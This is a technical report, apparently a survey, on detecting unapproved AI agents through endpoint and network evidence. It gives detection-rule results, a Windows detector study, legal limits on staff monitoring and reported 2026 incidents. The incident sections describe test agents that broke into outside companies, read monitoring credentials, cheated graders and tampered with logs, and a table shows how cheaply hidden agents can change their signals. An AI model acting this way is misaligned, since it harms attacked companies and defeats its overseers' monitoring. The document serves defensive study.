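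| Type of rule | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
|---|---|---|
| Access to stored credentials | 56.2% | 10% or less |
| Execution of commands and programs | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Programs with a low reputation | 4.1% | 10% or less |
| Evasion of security software | 4.1% or less | 38.5% |
| Command and control | 4.1% or less | 34.0% |

The credential rule triggered most often, with 42.6% of the hits in its group, detects programs that decrypt passwords and other secrets stored in a browser. One program that triggered it was GStack, an add-on for coding agents that lets Claude Code operate a browser. GStack used PowerShell, a Windows command shell, to decrypt the browser's data. Sophos considers this case almost certainly harmless but thinks blocking it was right, because password-stealing malware does the same thing.

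In another case, Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official website. It used a Windows tool that attackers often misuse for downloads, so a rule blocked it. Codex tried several variations over about ten minutes and then switched to a second tool, which another rule blocked. Sophos points out that this persistence used to distinguish a human attacker from a simple script, but agents now routinely try alternatives when a command fails.

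Some cases may not have been harmless. A process started by Claude Code closed the browser and ran a script that read the browser's stored credentials, and another command listed the credentials saved in Windows. The user had started Claude Code with permission prompts turned off. Sophos says the credential listing alone would be enough for one of its analysts to call the customer. Cursor, another coding agent, tried to place a script in the Windows startup folder, and Sophos couldn't establish why.

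The percentages are shares of the machines with alarms, so they don't show how often agents cause such alarms. Sophos doesn't say how many machines had alarms or how many ran agents without triggering any. The sample may be small, because the three published blocking shares would fit a total of only 73 machines (41, 21 and 3 of them), though larger totals also fit. Sophos calls the data a short first look and says the effect on its telemetry is not yet large.

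These figures are consistent with Suricata and RITA raising no alerts, because the rules match processes and command lines on the endpoint, most of which never produce network traffic. Even the "command and control" category contains endpoint rules, so its 34.0% doesn't mean that agents looked like beacons to a network sensor.

Sophos is adjusting some rules and leaving others unchanged. One rule, more than five years old, detects formatting that attackers have used to disguise PowerShell commands. Agents now write similar commands, so Sophos has narrowed the rule. But it wants rules against reading browser passwords to keep firing whether a person or an agent is responsible. A company that exempted everything an approved agent does would lose these warnings on the machines where an agent can run commands.

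### Rules written for agents

Normal agent traffic can hide an intruder's activity, so several vendors and independent developers have written rules specifically for agent traffic. Most of these rules are meant to detect attacks on or through agents, not the presence of an agent.

The rules in senturkselim's *Building 646 Suricata Rules to Detect AI Agent Threats* are the closest to traditional signatures. The developer wrote them in response to attacks on OpenClaw users in early 2026, which included more than 1,184 malicious add-ons and a remote-control program spread through software packages with misleading names. Known malware of this kind may contain fixed strings or addresses that Suricata can match.

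Splunk's *MCP Prompt Injection* searches MCP messages for common prompt injection phrases, such as "IGNORE PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS". An attacker who words the instruction differently may evade the search. The search could also raise a false alarm when an agent reads an article about prompt injection that quotes these phrases.

Other products examine how an agent and its tools interact. Palo Alto Networks' *MCP Threats Detection* describes a scanner that checks tool definitions, requests and results for manipulation, and blocks messages that would expose passwords or API keys. Mooney's *MCP security risks* explains how companies that run their own MCP servers can write rules to search the servers' logs for signs of trouble, for example abnormal tool calls or repeated login failures. These logs are available without TLS inspection but cover only the company's own servers.

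CrowdStrike checks MCP messages at a proxy between client and server. According to CrowdStrike's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) collector*, the proxy also works with desktop applications whose code an enterprise can't change, such as Claude Desktop. But someone must first route the application's MCP traffic through the proxy, so the proxy is better for protecting known agents than for finding unknown ones.

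Sohail suggests scripts for Suricata or Zeek that follow an MCP exchange across messages and flag unusual tool arguments or too many commands. The scripts would need TLS inspection, and any that wait for an initialize message would fail with the July 2026 version of MCP.

A company that only wants to find agents can use a much simpler Suricata rule, such as one that matches MCP's version header in decrypted requests.

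None of these descriptions gives a false-positive rate or recall. If a company's agents make 100,000 remote tool calls a day, a rule that wrongly flags one in 10,000 raises ten false alarms a day. Before a company lets such a rule block anything, it can estimate the rule's precision on its own traffic by running it in alert-only mode for a few weeks and having analysts check a sample of the alerts. To estimate recall, the company also needs test attacks that the rule's author didn't use when writing it.

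## Why behaviour alone misleads, and what endpoint evidence adds

Agents trigger rules written for intruders because they do some of the same things, as Sophos's alarm counts show. At CrowdStrike, leads (suspicious events that may deserve a closer look) triggered by agents now arrive 2.5 times as often as those triggered by people. A company looking for agents also has to distinguish them from ordinary developer tools, which hold encrypted connections and run commands too. Canale and Soulis argue that a detector can't reliably tell them apart from their behaviour alone.

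### The behavioural-twin argument

They divide everything an observer can record about a program into identity and behaviour. Identity covers any text that names a particular product or service, such as a publisher's signature, a package name, a host name or an address range. Behaviour covers the rest, including which processes a program starts, which files it changes, and the number, timing and volume of its connections. Generic names such as python.exe count as behaviour because they indicate the kind of process but not the product.

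For a program *p*, write β(*p*) for its behaviour and ι(*p*) for its identity. Programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if

β(*a*) = β(*b*) and ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*)

A detector *f* that uses only β must give *a* and *b* the same verdict, *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*). If *a* is an agent and *b* is not, the detector either misses *a* or falsely flags *b*.

Suppose a script keeps an open connection to a model service and passes commands to a shell. If its author replaces the model service with a package index, the script becomes ordinary automation, but its processes and connections look the same.

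Canale and Soulis call the proof trivial. Its practical importance depends on how many ordinary programs are nearly twins, and developers' machines run many of them. For example, npm install, which adds JavaScript libraries to a project, downloads packages over TLS and may run their installation scripts in a shell. A code editor keeps TLS connections open while its built-in terminal runs whatever the developer types.

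Canale and Soulis concede that a detector could use finer details of behaviour, such as token streaming or how soon an agent runs its next command after the model's answer ends. A package index doesn't stream tokens, so substituting one for the model service would change a real agent's traffic, and the result would no longer be an exact twin. Nobody has yet tested such a detector on real agents and real automation. On an endpoint, they think reading the service's name takes less effort than inferring it from timing and gives a result that is easier to explain.

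Identity alone isn't enough either, since chat clients and agents share some services, so Agent Detector combines the two.

### How Agent Detector works

Agent Detector runs once an hour on Windows laptops under SYSTEM, an account with very broad rights. It reads the lists of running processes and open connections, the DNS cache, the registry and certain files, and sends no network requests. A scan has four main steps:

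1. It compares programs with 39 product signatures and connections with its catalogue of model services.
2. It looks for other links to a model, such as a local model server's port or a setting that redirects model calls to another address.
3. It applies the "probable agent" rule to each process linked to a model, looking for a shell or interpreter among the processes it started.
4. It combines the evidence into one finding per tool and user, with a confidence level and a status of active, recent, installed or left over from a removed program.

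The amount of evidence varies greatly between products and home-made scripts. Canale and Soulis compared two agents on one laptop:

| Evidence | Claude Code | Home-made Python agent |
|---|---|---|
| Program identity | Recognised by its install path | Only python.exe |
| Processes | Runs cmd.exe and PowerShell | Runs cmd.exe |
| Network | Connected to Anthropic's address range | Connected to Anthropic's address range |
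| Installation | Editor extension, package and launcher | None |
| Configuration | Folders in the user's profile | None |
| History | Recent activity in its project folder | None |

An inventory of installed software would list Claude Code and miss the script. Agent Detector found the script through its connection and its shell.

### The Windows test

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine harmless workloads. They ran each one five times with ordinary user rights and five times with administrator rights, all on one laptop running Windows 11 Home.

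Most of the agents polled a real model service every five seconds over an open connection, using an invalid key, and sent a harmless command to an open shell with each poll. Other agents used a local model server, a browser or a relay named in a setting. The components were a program that loaded a module whose name resembled a model runtime's, an MCP server with no agent, and a script that contacted a model service but had no tools.

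Three of the harmless workloads were exact twins of agents that contacted Python's package index, the npm registry or Microsoft Graph, an interface to Microsoft's cloud services. Five others were developer tasks: running npm install, copying a repository with git, downloading a Python package, and building programs with .NET and Go. The remaining workload was a loop of git commands that had inherited a setting for a model's address but didn't use a model.

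For comparison, the researchers used two behavioural rules and a detector that recognised only product filenames. The narrower rule flags an interpreter, such as Python or Node.js, if it has a connection to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, and has started a shell. The broader rule flags any process that does both. The table gives the results under ordinary user rights, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. An agent counts as found if the detector caught it in at least three of the five runs.

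| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product filenames | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 (0–0.26) |
| Interpreter, port 443 and shell | 9 | 4 | 0.69 (0.39–0.91) | 0.75 (0.43–0.95) |
| Any process, port 443 and shell | 10 | 4 | 0.71 (0.42–0.92) | 0.83 (0.52–0.98) |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) |

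Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and npm install. Both missed the agent with a local model and the one that controlled a browser instead of a shell. The narrower rule also missed an agent whose copy of Node.js the researchers had renamed updater.exe. The broader rule flagged Claude Code among the laptop's real programs, but also the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer.

On a company network, the precision of these rules would fall below the reported figure of about 0.7. Suppose 200 of 10,000 devices have agents, and a tenth of the others trigger the narrower rule by running npm install or something similar. With a recall of 0.75, the rule would find 150 agents and raise 980 false alarms, so only 13% of its alarms would be correct.

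### How far the perfect score can be trusted

With no false alarms in nine harmless workloads, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 28%, at 95% confidence. That limit is only a rough guide, because the workloads weren't a random sample of what employees run.

The majority rule hides four missed detections. Agent Detector found the OpenAI agent and an agent with intermittent connections in three of five runs each, so it detected 56 of 60 agent runs, or 93%. With administrator rights, it missed the intermittent agent in every run, so it found 11 of the 12 agents. The researchers attribute this difference to the timing of the scans, not to the rights.

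For the intermittent agent and the one that drove a browser, Agent Detector established only that a program used a model. If only "probable agent" findings count, it found 10 of 12 agents, as many as the broader behavioural rule but without that rule's false alarms.

Canale and Soulis also corrected the detector after seeing its mistakes. The first version raised a false alarm about the git loop. The next version missed all four agents whose providers are behind a CDN, because it searched the DNS cache incorrectly. The corrections work on these five cases, but the cases are no longer an independent test of the detector.

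The timing of the scans also favoured detection. Each observation began eight seconds after the agent started, while the provider's name was usually still in the DNS cache. In normal use, the next scan could be almost an hour away, and the study's experiment on DNS expiry shows how quickly that evidence disappears.

The bench's most important omission is a harmless program that uses a model and also runs commands. An editor might send code to a model for autocompletion while a developer types commands in its terminal. A release script might ask a model for a summary and then run git. Either could meet the "probable agent" rule without being an agent. None of the nine harmless workloads contacts a model, so the bench doesn't measure how often the rule would mislabel such programs.

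### Agents that the scans missed

Agent Detector missed the agents in all three further tests of known gaps: the one with an unlisted relay written into its code, one that ran for five seconds and ended before the scan, and one inside WSL 2, which runs Linux in a virtual machine on Windows. The behavioural rules flagged only the agent with the relay, and they would also have flagged a harmless program that behaved the same way.

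Windows keeps a history of programs that have run, but for the five-second agent it recorded only python.exe. An hourly scan has about a 1 in 720 chance of coinciding with a five-second script that runs once at a random time.

Network records can help with two of these three gaps. The five-second agent's lookup would still be in the company's DNS log after the agent ended, and traffic from WSL 2 still leaves through the laptop's network connection. Neither endpoint evidence nor network records would identify an unlisted relay.

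Many real agents are active only part of the time. To measure how this affects detection, Canale and Soulis ran an agent that called a model every ten seconds, closed each connection five seconds later and started a new shell for every command. They scanned it 40 times at random intervals over about seven minutes. Agent Detector reported it in 15 scans (38%, confidence interval 23% to 54%). It reported a "probable agent" in only four, because that result required the connection and the shell to be open at the same time.

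If this agent were working during three hourly scans, the chance of at least one finding would be about 76%, but only 27% for a "probable agent" finding. These percentages apply only to the tested pattern, because nobody has measured how often real agents have an identifiable connection open.

### Configuration files as evidence

An agent's files remain on disk when it isn't running. Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor define their MCP servers in files in the user's profile, such as .claude.json for Claude Code and .codex/config.toml for Codex. These files can reveal local MCP servers that network monitoring misses.

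An MCP configuration shows that someone set up a server, but not that an agent has used it. Agent Detector reads only the files in the user's profile, so it misses servers that a developer defines in a project file such as .mcp.json.

Folders can also be misleading. On the test laptop, three programs had left folders behind after being removed. An earlier version of the catalogue also listed GitHub Copilot's command-line agent as a leftover, because another Copilot product now used its old folder.

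Configuration files are especially useful when combined with network logs. If one contains the address of an unfamiliar remote MCP server, an analyst can search the company's DNS logs for other devices that looked it up, even if the server's name doesn't contain "mcp". The analyst can do the same with the host in `OPENAI_BASE_URL`, a setting that tells some programs where to send model calls. If that host is unlisted, Agent Detector reports a possible relay.

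MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes techniques for finding and changing an agent's configuration, so an unexplained change to these files deserves attention.

### Joining network and endpoint records

An hourly scan takes snapshots, whereas continuous telemetry records events as they happen. Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool, can log new processes (event 1), network connections (event 3) and DNS queries (event 22), each with the process responsible. Here is an invented example of how an analyst could join these records to a network log:

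| Time | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | Sysmon event 1 | User p.novak starts python.exe with the script report.py, as process 4120 |
| 10:14:03 | Sysmon event 22 | Process 4120 looks up api.mistral.ai and receives 203.0.113.20 |
| 10:14:03 | Sysmon event 3 | Process 4120 connects from port 51544 to 203.0.113.20, port 443 |
| 10:14:03 | Network sensor | The laptop's port 51544 sends 480 kB to 203.0.113.20 and receives 3 kB |
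| 10:14:09 | Sysmon event 1 | Process 4120 starts cmd.exe |

The process number links the Sysmon records to each other, and the addresses, ports and time link them to the network record. Together, the records show that p.novak's script exchanged data with a model service and then started a shell. Windows reuses process numbers, so over longer periods the analyst should match records by the unique identifier that Sysmon gives each process.

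The join can fail if a proxy or VPN changes the laptop's address or port before the traffic reaches the sensor, or if the clocks are out of sync. Programs that bypass Windows' own DNS lookup may leave no event 22.

Canale and Soulis suggest a rule that flags any process that looks up a model service and then starts a shell. The rule could catch an agent that runs for only five seconds, but they didn't test it. Like "probable agent", it would have difficulty with editors and release scripts. The company would also have to collect and store many more events than an hourly scan produces.

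A company can also start with summaries from products it already has. *AI Usage Discovery Process with Cloudflare ZTNA and CrowdStrike Exposure Management* (2026), a procedure from the State University of New York, combines network logs with an endpoint tool. An administrator filters Cloudflare's dashboard for AI applications and MCP servers to identify their users. The dashboard covers only the last 24 hours by default, so the administrator needs to select a longer period to find occasional users.

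### Microsoft's discovery of local agents

Microsoft builds much of this join into Defender for Endpoint, its security software for devices. Defender identifies an agent when it observes the agent's process running. Microsoft counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so someone running Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop appears in the inventory as a single entry. The count therefore measures how widely employees use agents rather than how many agents are running at once.

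An entry records the agent's version and process, the associated device and user, when Defender first saw the agent, any MCP servers Defender found, and whether the agent approves its own actions. Analysts can search this information alongside records of processes, files, network activity and logins, according to *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026). They can also turn a search into an alert, for example to flag an agent that approves its own actions on a privileged user's device.

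One of the sample searches, which Microsoft describes as mapping agents to users, looks up the device an agent runs on and lists everyone with access to that device. On a shared computer, this could include people who have never used the agent, so the user in the inventory entry is better evidence.

Coverage has grown quickly. In June 2026, Shteinberg counted more than 20 types of agent on Windows and macOS, including command-line agents, editors, desktop assistants and local model programs. On 19 October, Microsoft added 35 types for a total of 60, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) and JC's *Microsoft apresenta nova abordagem para proteger organizações contra riscos de agentes* (2026). At its Ignite conference in November, Microsoft said the number was growing to 65, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows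 PCs* (2026), a summary of a Dark Reading article.

These totals don't apply to every Microsoft screen or function. In late August, the separate Shadow AI page in the Microsoft 365 admin centre covered seven agents, and administrators could block only OpenClaw (Microsoft, 2026). The page can show how many domains an agent contacted, how many requests it made and how much data it exchanged, but only if the company uses Global Secure Access, Microsoft's service for routing traffic.

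Discovery also depends on the device, which in June had to be enrolled in Defender, with a Plan 2 licence and Microsoft's own antivirus in active mode. *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* (Miller, 2026) noted that the features were still in preview and protected only a narrow range of agents from abuse.

The biggest gap is in detecting home-made agents. Canale and Soulis found nothing in Microsoft's documentation about how Defender would discover an agent that isn't on the list of products. A longer list doesn't solve this, but a company could use Defender for known products and a rule based on model services and shells for other agents.

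### Inform, block or watch silently

The consequences of a false alarm depend on how the company responds to it. The table uses the earlier example of the detector with a 5% false-positive rate, which flagged 490 agent-free devices in the company with 10,000 devices.

| Response | Cost of 490 false alarms |
|---|---|
| Watch silently | About 82 hours of analysts' time, at ten minutes each; records about people who did nothing wrong |
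| Inform the user | 490 people see an unjustified warning, up to eight times each in a working day if it returns every hour |
| Block the program | Up to 490 people can't use software they may need |

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent with at least medium confidence, it informs the user by opening a window that lists the tools and links to the company's policy. The window has no close button, and users have to tick a box before they can accept. The window reappears at every scan that still finds the agent.

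Canale and Soulis argue that most people who use unapproved agents mean well and may not know the rules, and that blocking pushes them towards personal devices and other places the company can't see. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test whether the notice changes what people do. Showing it every hour could also teach people to click without reading. A recorded acceptance doesn't prove that someone read the text, because any program running under the user's account can write the same record, and an agent that operates the desktop might tick the box.

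Users "are not notified or affected" by Microsoft's discovery, according to Microsoft deployment guidance quoted by Canale and Soulis. Silence makes sense during a trial, because an employer can measure false alarms before interrupting anyone. It also avoids warning an intruder. But employees who don't know their agent has been flagged can't explain a mistake or switch to an approved tool.

It is easier to justify blocking a dangerous action than an entire program. Defender's runtime protection can record or block malicious instructions before an agent acts on them, and it notifies the user when it blocks one. In June, this protection covered Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. Microsoft announced further controls in October. According to Mynavi News, these can limit an agent to reading data, require a person's approval for important actions, and isolate or stop the agent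 if the risk is high.

A finding can also lead to approval. C1, a vendor of identity software, scans endpoints for MCP configurations, unapproved assistants and unencrypted API tokens. According to Help Net Security's *C1 adds shadow AI discovery to its identity governance platform*, security teams then assign each finding an owner, put it through the same request and review process they use for employees' access rights, and remove access that nobody needs anymore.

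### What the law asks of such monitoring

A detector that reports which tools a person uses is a form of staff monitoring. Canale and Soulis examine the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and French employment law, which they consider among the strictest rules, but other countries' rules differ.

Under the GDPR, an employer needs a legal basis for collecting the data. This is typically its legitimate interest in keeping its systems secure, although public authorities can't rely on that basis for their official tasks. Consent is rarely a valid basis, because employees often aren't free to refuse. Employees who accept Agent Detector's notice are therefore only acknowledging the information in it, not consenting to the collection.

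The employer may collect only the data it needs. Agent Detector records the names of tools and API-key settings, but not prompts, file contents or the keys themselves. Its hourly findings still build up into a timeline of when someone works with an agent. Leaving user names out of reports doesn't prevent this, because a laptop usually belongs to one person. The employer should decide in advance how long to keep the findings and who can search them.

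Employees also have a right to know about the monitoring. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk to their rights, the employer must first assess whether it is necessary and proportionate. Canale and Soulis advise companies to assume that a sensor on every laptop needs such an assessment.

French law requires employers to tell employees about a monitoring tool before it collects information about them. Companies with at least 50 employees must also inform and consult the works council before introducing the tool. A silent trial can therefore omit pop-up windows, but the employer must still announce it beforehand. The researchers say their proposed field study would have to wait for these steps.

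The French data-protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would work. An employer that decrypts all traffic to look for agents would therefore probably have to explain why a list of contacted services and installed tools isn't enough.

The notice may also help with the EU's AI Act, which since July 2026 has required companies that deploy AI systems to support their staff's understanding of AI. Canale and Soulis don't claim that a notice is sufficient, or that an employer counts as the deployer of a tool an employee uses without permission. They also removed a sentence that made users responsible for everything an agent does on their computer. That sentence could misstate the law in countries such as France, where employees' liability to their employer is limited.

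## Agents hidden on purpose and the intrusions of 2026

The methods described so far work best when nobody tries to defeat them. That is probably the usual situation, if Canale and Soulis are right that most people who use unapproved agents mean well. But some people hide their agents, and some agents do things nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems during tests.

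### What each kind of agent leaves visible

An employee who installs Claude Code without asking, but doesn't try to hide it, leaves every signal intact, from DNS lookups to configuration files. If the company misses this agent, the cause is a gap in its monitoring, such as an outdated catalogue.

A person hiding an agent can change name-based signals, for example by renaming the program or using an unlisted relay. The agent still has to get answers from a model, send it the output of its tools, and act on files or applications. The endpoint can record the commands it runs, and internal applications record the account it uses. If the person can switch off the laptop's monitoring, network logs become more important because the company keeps them elsewhere. A relay doesn't prove that someone is hiding an agent, since an employee may use one because it is cheaper or because a colleague set it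 up.

An agent the company approved may leave its permitted scope. Its process, account and connection to the model look the same afterwards, so a detector that only checks whether an agent is present will miss the change. The agent's destinations and actions do change, such as when it contacts a new host, scans ports or uses someone else's credential. A company that runs the agent may also have a transcript of the model's output and tool calls.

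The owner of the attacked system has much less evidence. The agent's calls to its model cross the network of whoever runs the agent, so the owner can't look for a connection to a model service.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Without the total number of runs, this count doesn't show how often agents behave this way.

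### What it costs to change a signal

| Signal | Cost of changing it | What it reveals if unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Program name, User-Agent, client name in MCP | A line of text; the agent works as before | Often the exact product |
| Provider's host name | A setting, and an intermediary that can read every prompt | That the device contacts a model service, and often which one |
| Client fingerprint | Different network software, or an imitation that is consistent on several layers | The network library |
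| MCP version header | A custom client, and no access to servers that enforce the header | That a program uses MCP |
| Size and timing of packets | Slower work or more traffic; a retrained classifier may still recognise the pattern | A probability that the traffic comes from an agent |
| Contact with a model somewhere | Hardware for a local model, which is usually less capable | Only an encrypted connection, if the destination is unknown |
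| Effects on files, accounts and applications | Giving up part of the task | What happened, but not whether an agent did it |

The signals most specific to AI agents are also the easiest to change. Contact with a model is much harder to avoid, but so many programs make encrypted connections that the connection alone is weak evidence of an agent. When an agent is hidden on purpose, a company therefore has to rely on evidence that also fits many ordinary programs.

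Names are still worth checking because most employees have no reason to change them, and someone who does change them may miss one. For example, a program that sends its model calls through a relay may still connect to its maker's servers to get updates or report usage statistics.

### The incidents disclosed in July 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the benchmark's solutions.

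Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups the six runs into three incidents. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment, which belonged to Anthropic's partner Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake.

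| Incident | When it happened | When someone noticed | Who noticed | From what record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents gain unauthorised internet access | By 26 May | Around the same time | An internal OpenAI team | Not disclosed |
| Agents take over an internal OpenAI service | From 26 June | In part on 27 June, more fully on 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | An alert about a port sweep; another alert after the service failed |
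| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Early in the week of 13 July | Hugging Face | The victim's security telemetry |
| OpenAI links its agents to that break-in | 11–13 July | 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Stolen credentials that both companies had found |
| Agents attack OpenAI's own infrastructure | 9–19 July | 19 July | OpenAI | An alert about unusual identity-related API calls |
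| Claude Opus 4.7 breaks into a company in four runs | Not disclosed | 23–24 July | Anthropic | Agent transcripts |
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious Python package, then enters a security company's systems | Not disclosed | The package within about an hour; the break-in on 23–24 July | Python's package index; Anthropic | Not disclosed for the package; agent transcripts |
| An internal Anthropic model breaks into a company | Not disclosed | 23–24 July | Anthropic | Agent transcripts |

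Anthropic gives no separate dates for its three incidents, but the earliest go back to April.

### Whether network monitoring noticed first

Neither laboratory credits network monitoring with discovering a break-in at another company. The closest case is the alert of 27 June, the day after the agents took over an internal service. It flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many ports to see which respond. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary, and the company didn't act on the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

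The alert of 19 July came from records of identity-related API calls and concerned an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to OpenAI, that attack played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. The company therefore discovered its role in the break-in indirectly, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, which had turned up an OpenAI host name and the same outside account. The two companies made the connection by comparing records each had collected separately.

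Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from routine noise in its security telemetry. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a combination of signals with revealing the attack, but doesn't state how many came from the network. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* mentions signals from running programs and from the company's central log system. According to Hatagale, the system detected the attack but didn't give the alert a high enough priority to page the staff on call, which delayed the response. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

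Anthropic found all three of its incidents in transcripts, and it acknowledges that it and Irregular could have examined the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. In one run, the model scanned about 9,000 targets, which should stand out in the flow records of a machine that is supposed to have no internet access. Nobody had checked the network evidence closely enough in these cases, so they don't show that it was missing.

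Network evidence would also have been easier to interpret than transcripts. With six runs to find among 141,006, a transcript monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have flagged about 141 harmless runs along with the six. In a test environment that should have no internet access, any successful outside connection means something is wrong, even if the connection itself is harmless.

### How long detection took

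Hugging Face seems to have taken about two days to detect the agents, which entered its systems early on Saturday, 11 July. The company wrote on Thursday, 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". In its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the last recovered action is from Monday afternoon.

OpenAI took longer. Its agents regained access to the internet on 8 July, and the alert that started the investigation came eleven and a half days later. That was more than eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face, which had already published its disclosure. Responders began stopping the test runs five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool.

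Anthropic's earliest incidents went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. Once the company started looking, it found all three within two days. The two victims it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

These times can't be averaged into a typical detection time, because the table omits incidents that nobody has discovered. The models also had instructions to carry out attacks and ran without some of the usual safeguards, whereas an office agent normally has no such instructions and less freedom. But most companies keep far fewer records of their agents than an AI laboratory does.

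### An agent or only an intrusion

Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system in its disclosure, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the attack, and considered a commercial model that someone had manipulated or one with public weights and no restrictions. The model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model.

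The full account relies only partly on the victim's network traffic. According to the timeline quoted by Schneier on Security, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server the agents had used as a base, then compared them with its platform's logs. The recovered logs contained about 17,600 actions. The agents had encrypted many of the commands and results they sent, so TLS inspection alone wouldn't have revealed them.

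The attacker's speed was limited evidence of an agent. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 7,677 actions for 11 July, or about five a minute around the clock. One person couldn't keep this up, but an ordinary script could. To tell an agent from a script, an investigator has to look at what the attacker does after a failure, for example whether it writes a new command based on the error message.

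Hugging Face used language models to analyse the logs, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because the logs contained real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on its own servers. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

OpenAI's responders, by contrast, knew on 27 June that agents were responsible but underestimated the intrusion. Python's package index treated the package from Anthropic's test as malware and removed it, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone at the index recognised an agent.

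A company can often stop an intrusion without knowing an agent is behind it. Elastic matched the stages of the Hugging Face attack to its existing detection rules, which cover credential theft and movement between systems. Elastic did this after the attack, so it is weaker evidence than an alert during the attack would have been. Knowing the attacker is an agent mainly helps with the response, because defenders can expect it to keep trying other routes at any hour.

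### Transcripts that agents try to change

Transcripts were the most useful record in Anthropic's cases, but an agent may have a reason to alter them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents in separate test environments that used an unauthorised message board. The agents worked for days on ways to make the scoring program accept cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs. The findings come from three researchers who spent a total of six days at OpenAI, one of whom summarises them in a post (Greenblatt, 2026).

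OpenAI also found such attempts, but none it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. Nearly all were aimed at the automated graders, and there was little sign that the agents wanted to deceive human reviewers. A company that relies on transcripts should store them where the agent can't write, and compare them with network logs. If a connection appears in the network log but not in the transcript, one of the two records is incomplete.

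OpenAI now uses automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning and actions. It estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for. Only someone who runs the agent or has its transcripts can monitor it this way, so Hugging Face couldn't have used this method itself.

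### Allowing only approved destinations

The main defence against hidden agents is to restrict where traffic can go rather than try to recognise every agent. A company keeps an allowlist of approved destinations, and its firewall or proxy blocks everything else. An agent's connection to an unlisted relay then fails even if nobody knows that the relay leads to a model. The company can use the log of blocked attempts to identify which device to investigate. The allowlist also limits an approved agent that goes outside its scope. A mandatory MCP gateway applies the same approach to tool calls only.

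An agent without a local model has to connect to something, and that connection is the hardest signal to remove. An allowlist uses this signal by checking only whether the company has approved the destination, so the company no longer has to determine whether an encrypted connection comes from an agent.

A list that is too short disrupts ordinary work. Employees visit new suppliers' websites, and developers download packages from sources nobody anticipated. If each user of the company's 10,000 devices needs one unlisted site a month, reviewers will receive about 480 requests per working day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take five people full time. If reviewers start approving requests without checking them, the list loses much of its value.

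Limiting outbound traffic to a list of approved destinations is much easier on machines with a narrow purpose. A payroll server or a test environment may need only a handful of destinations, so a connection to any other is a strong warning sign. OpenAI is restricting outbound traffic across its research systems in this way. Its high-risk workloads can't have direct or indirect internet access and can use only a service that provides cached web content for specific tasks. Companies could start by blocking unlisted destinations on servers and machines that run agents unattended, while only logging connections to them from office laptops.

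Like other network methods, an allowlist doesn't stop local models or cover laptops that bypass the company's network, and without a gateway it can't distinguish approved from unapproved agents that use the same provider.

Hidden agents can also use approved destinations. Many large platforms host material from anyone who opens an account, so approving one for legitimate work also allows access to everything else on it. In the July attack, the agents passed commands and results through public services of this kind. A list of approved IP addresses is even less precise, because approving a CDN's address allows access to every site served from it.

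OpenAI concluded that blocking a workload's direct internet access is not enough when the workload can reach a shared internal service with wider access. It therefore also has to restrict what those services can contact and prevent workloads from changing their own network rules. OpenAI is adding independent layers of control, decoys, and alerts for attempts to get around the controls.

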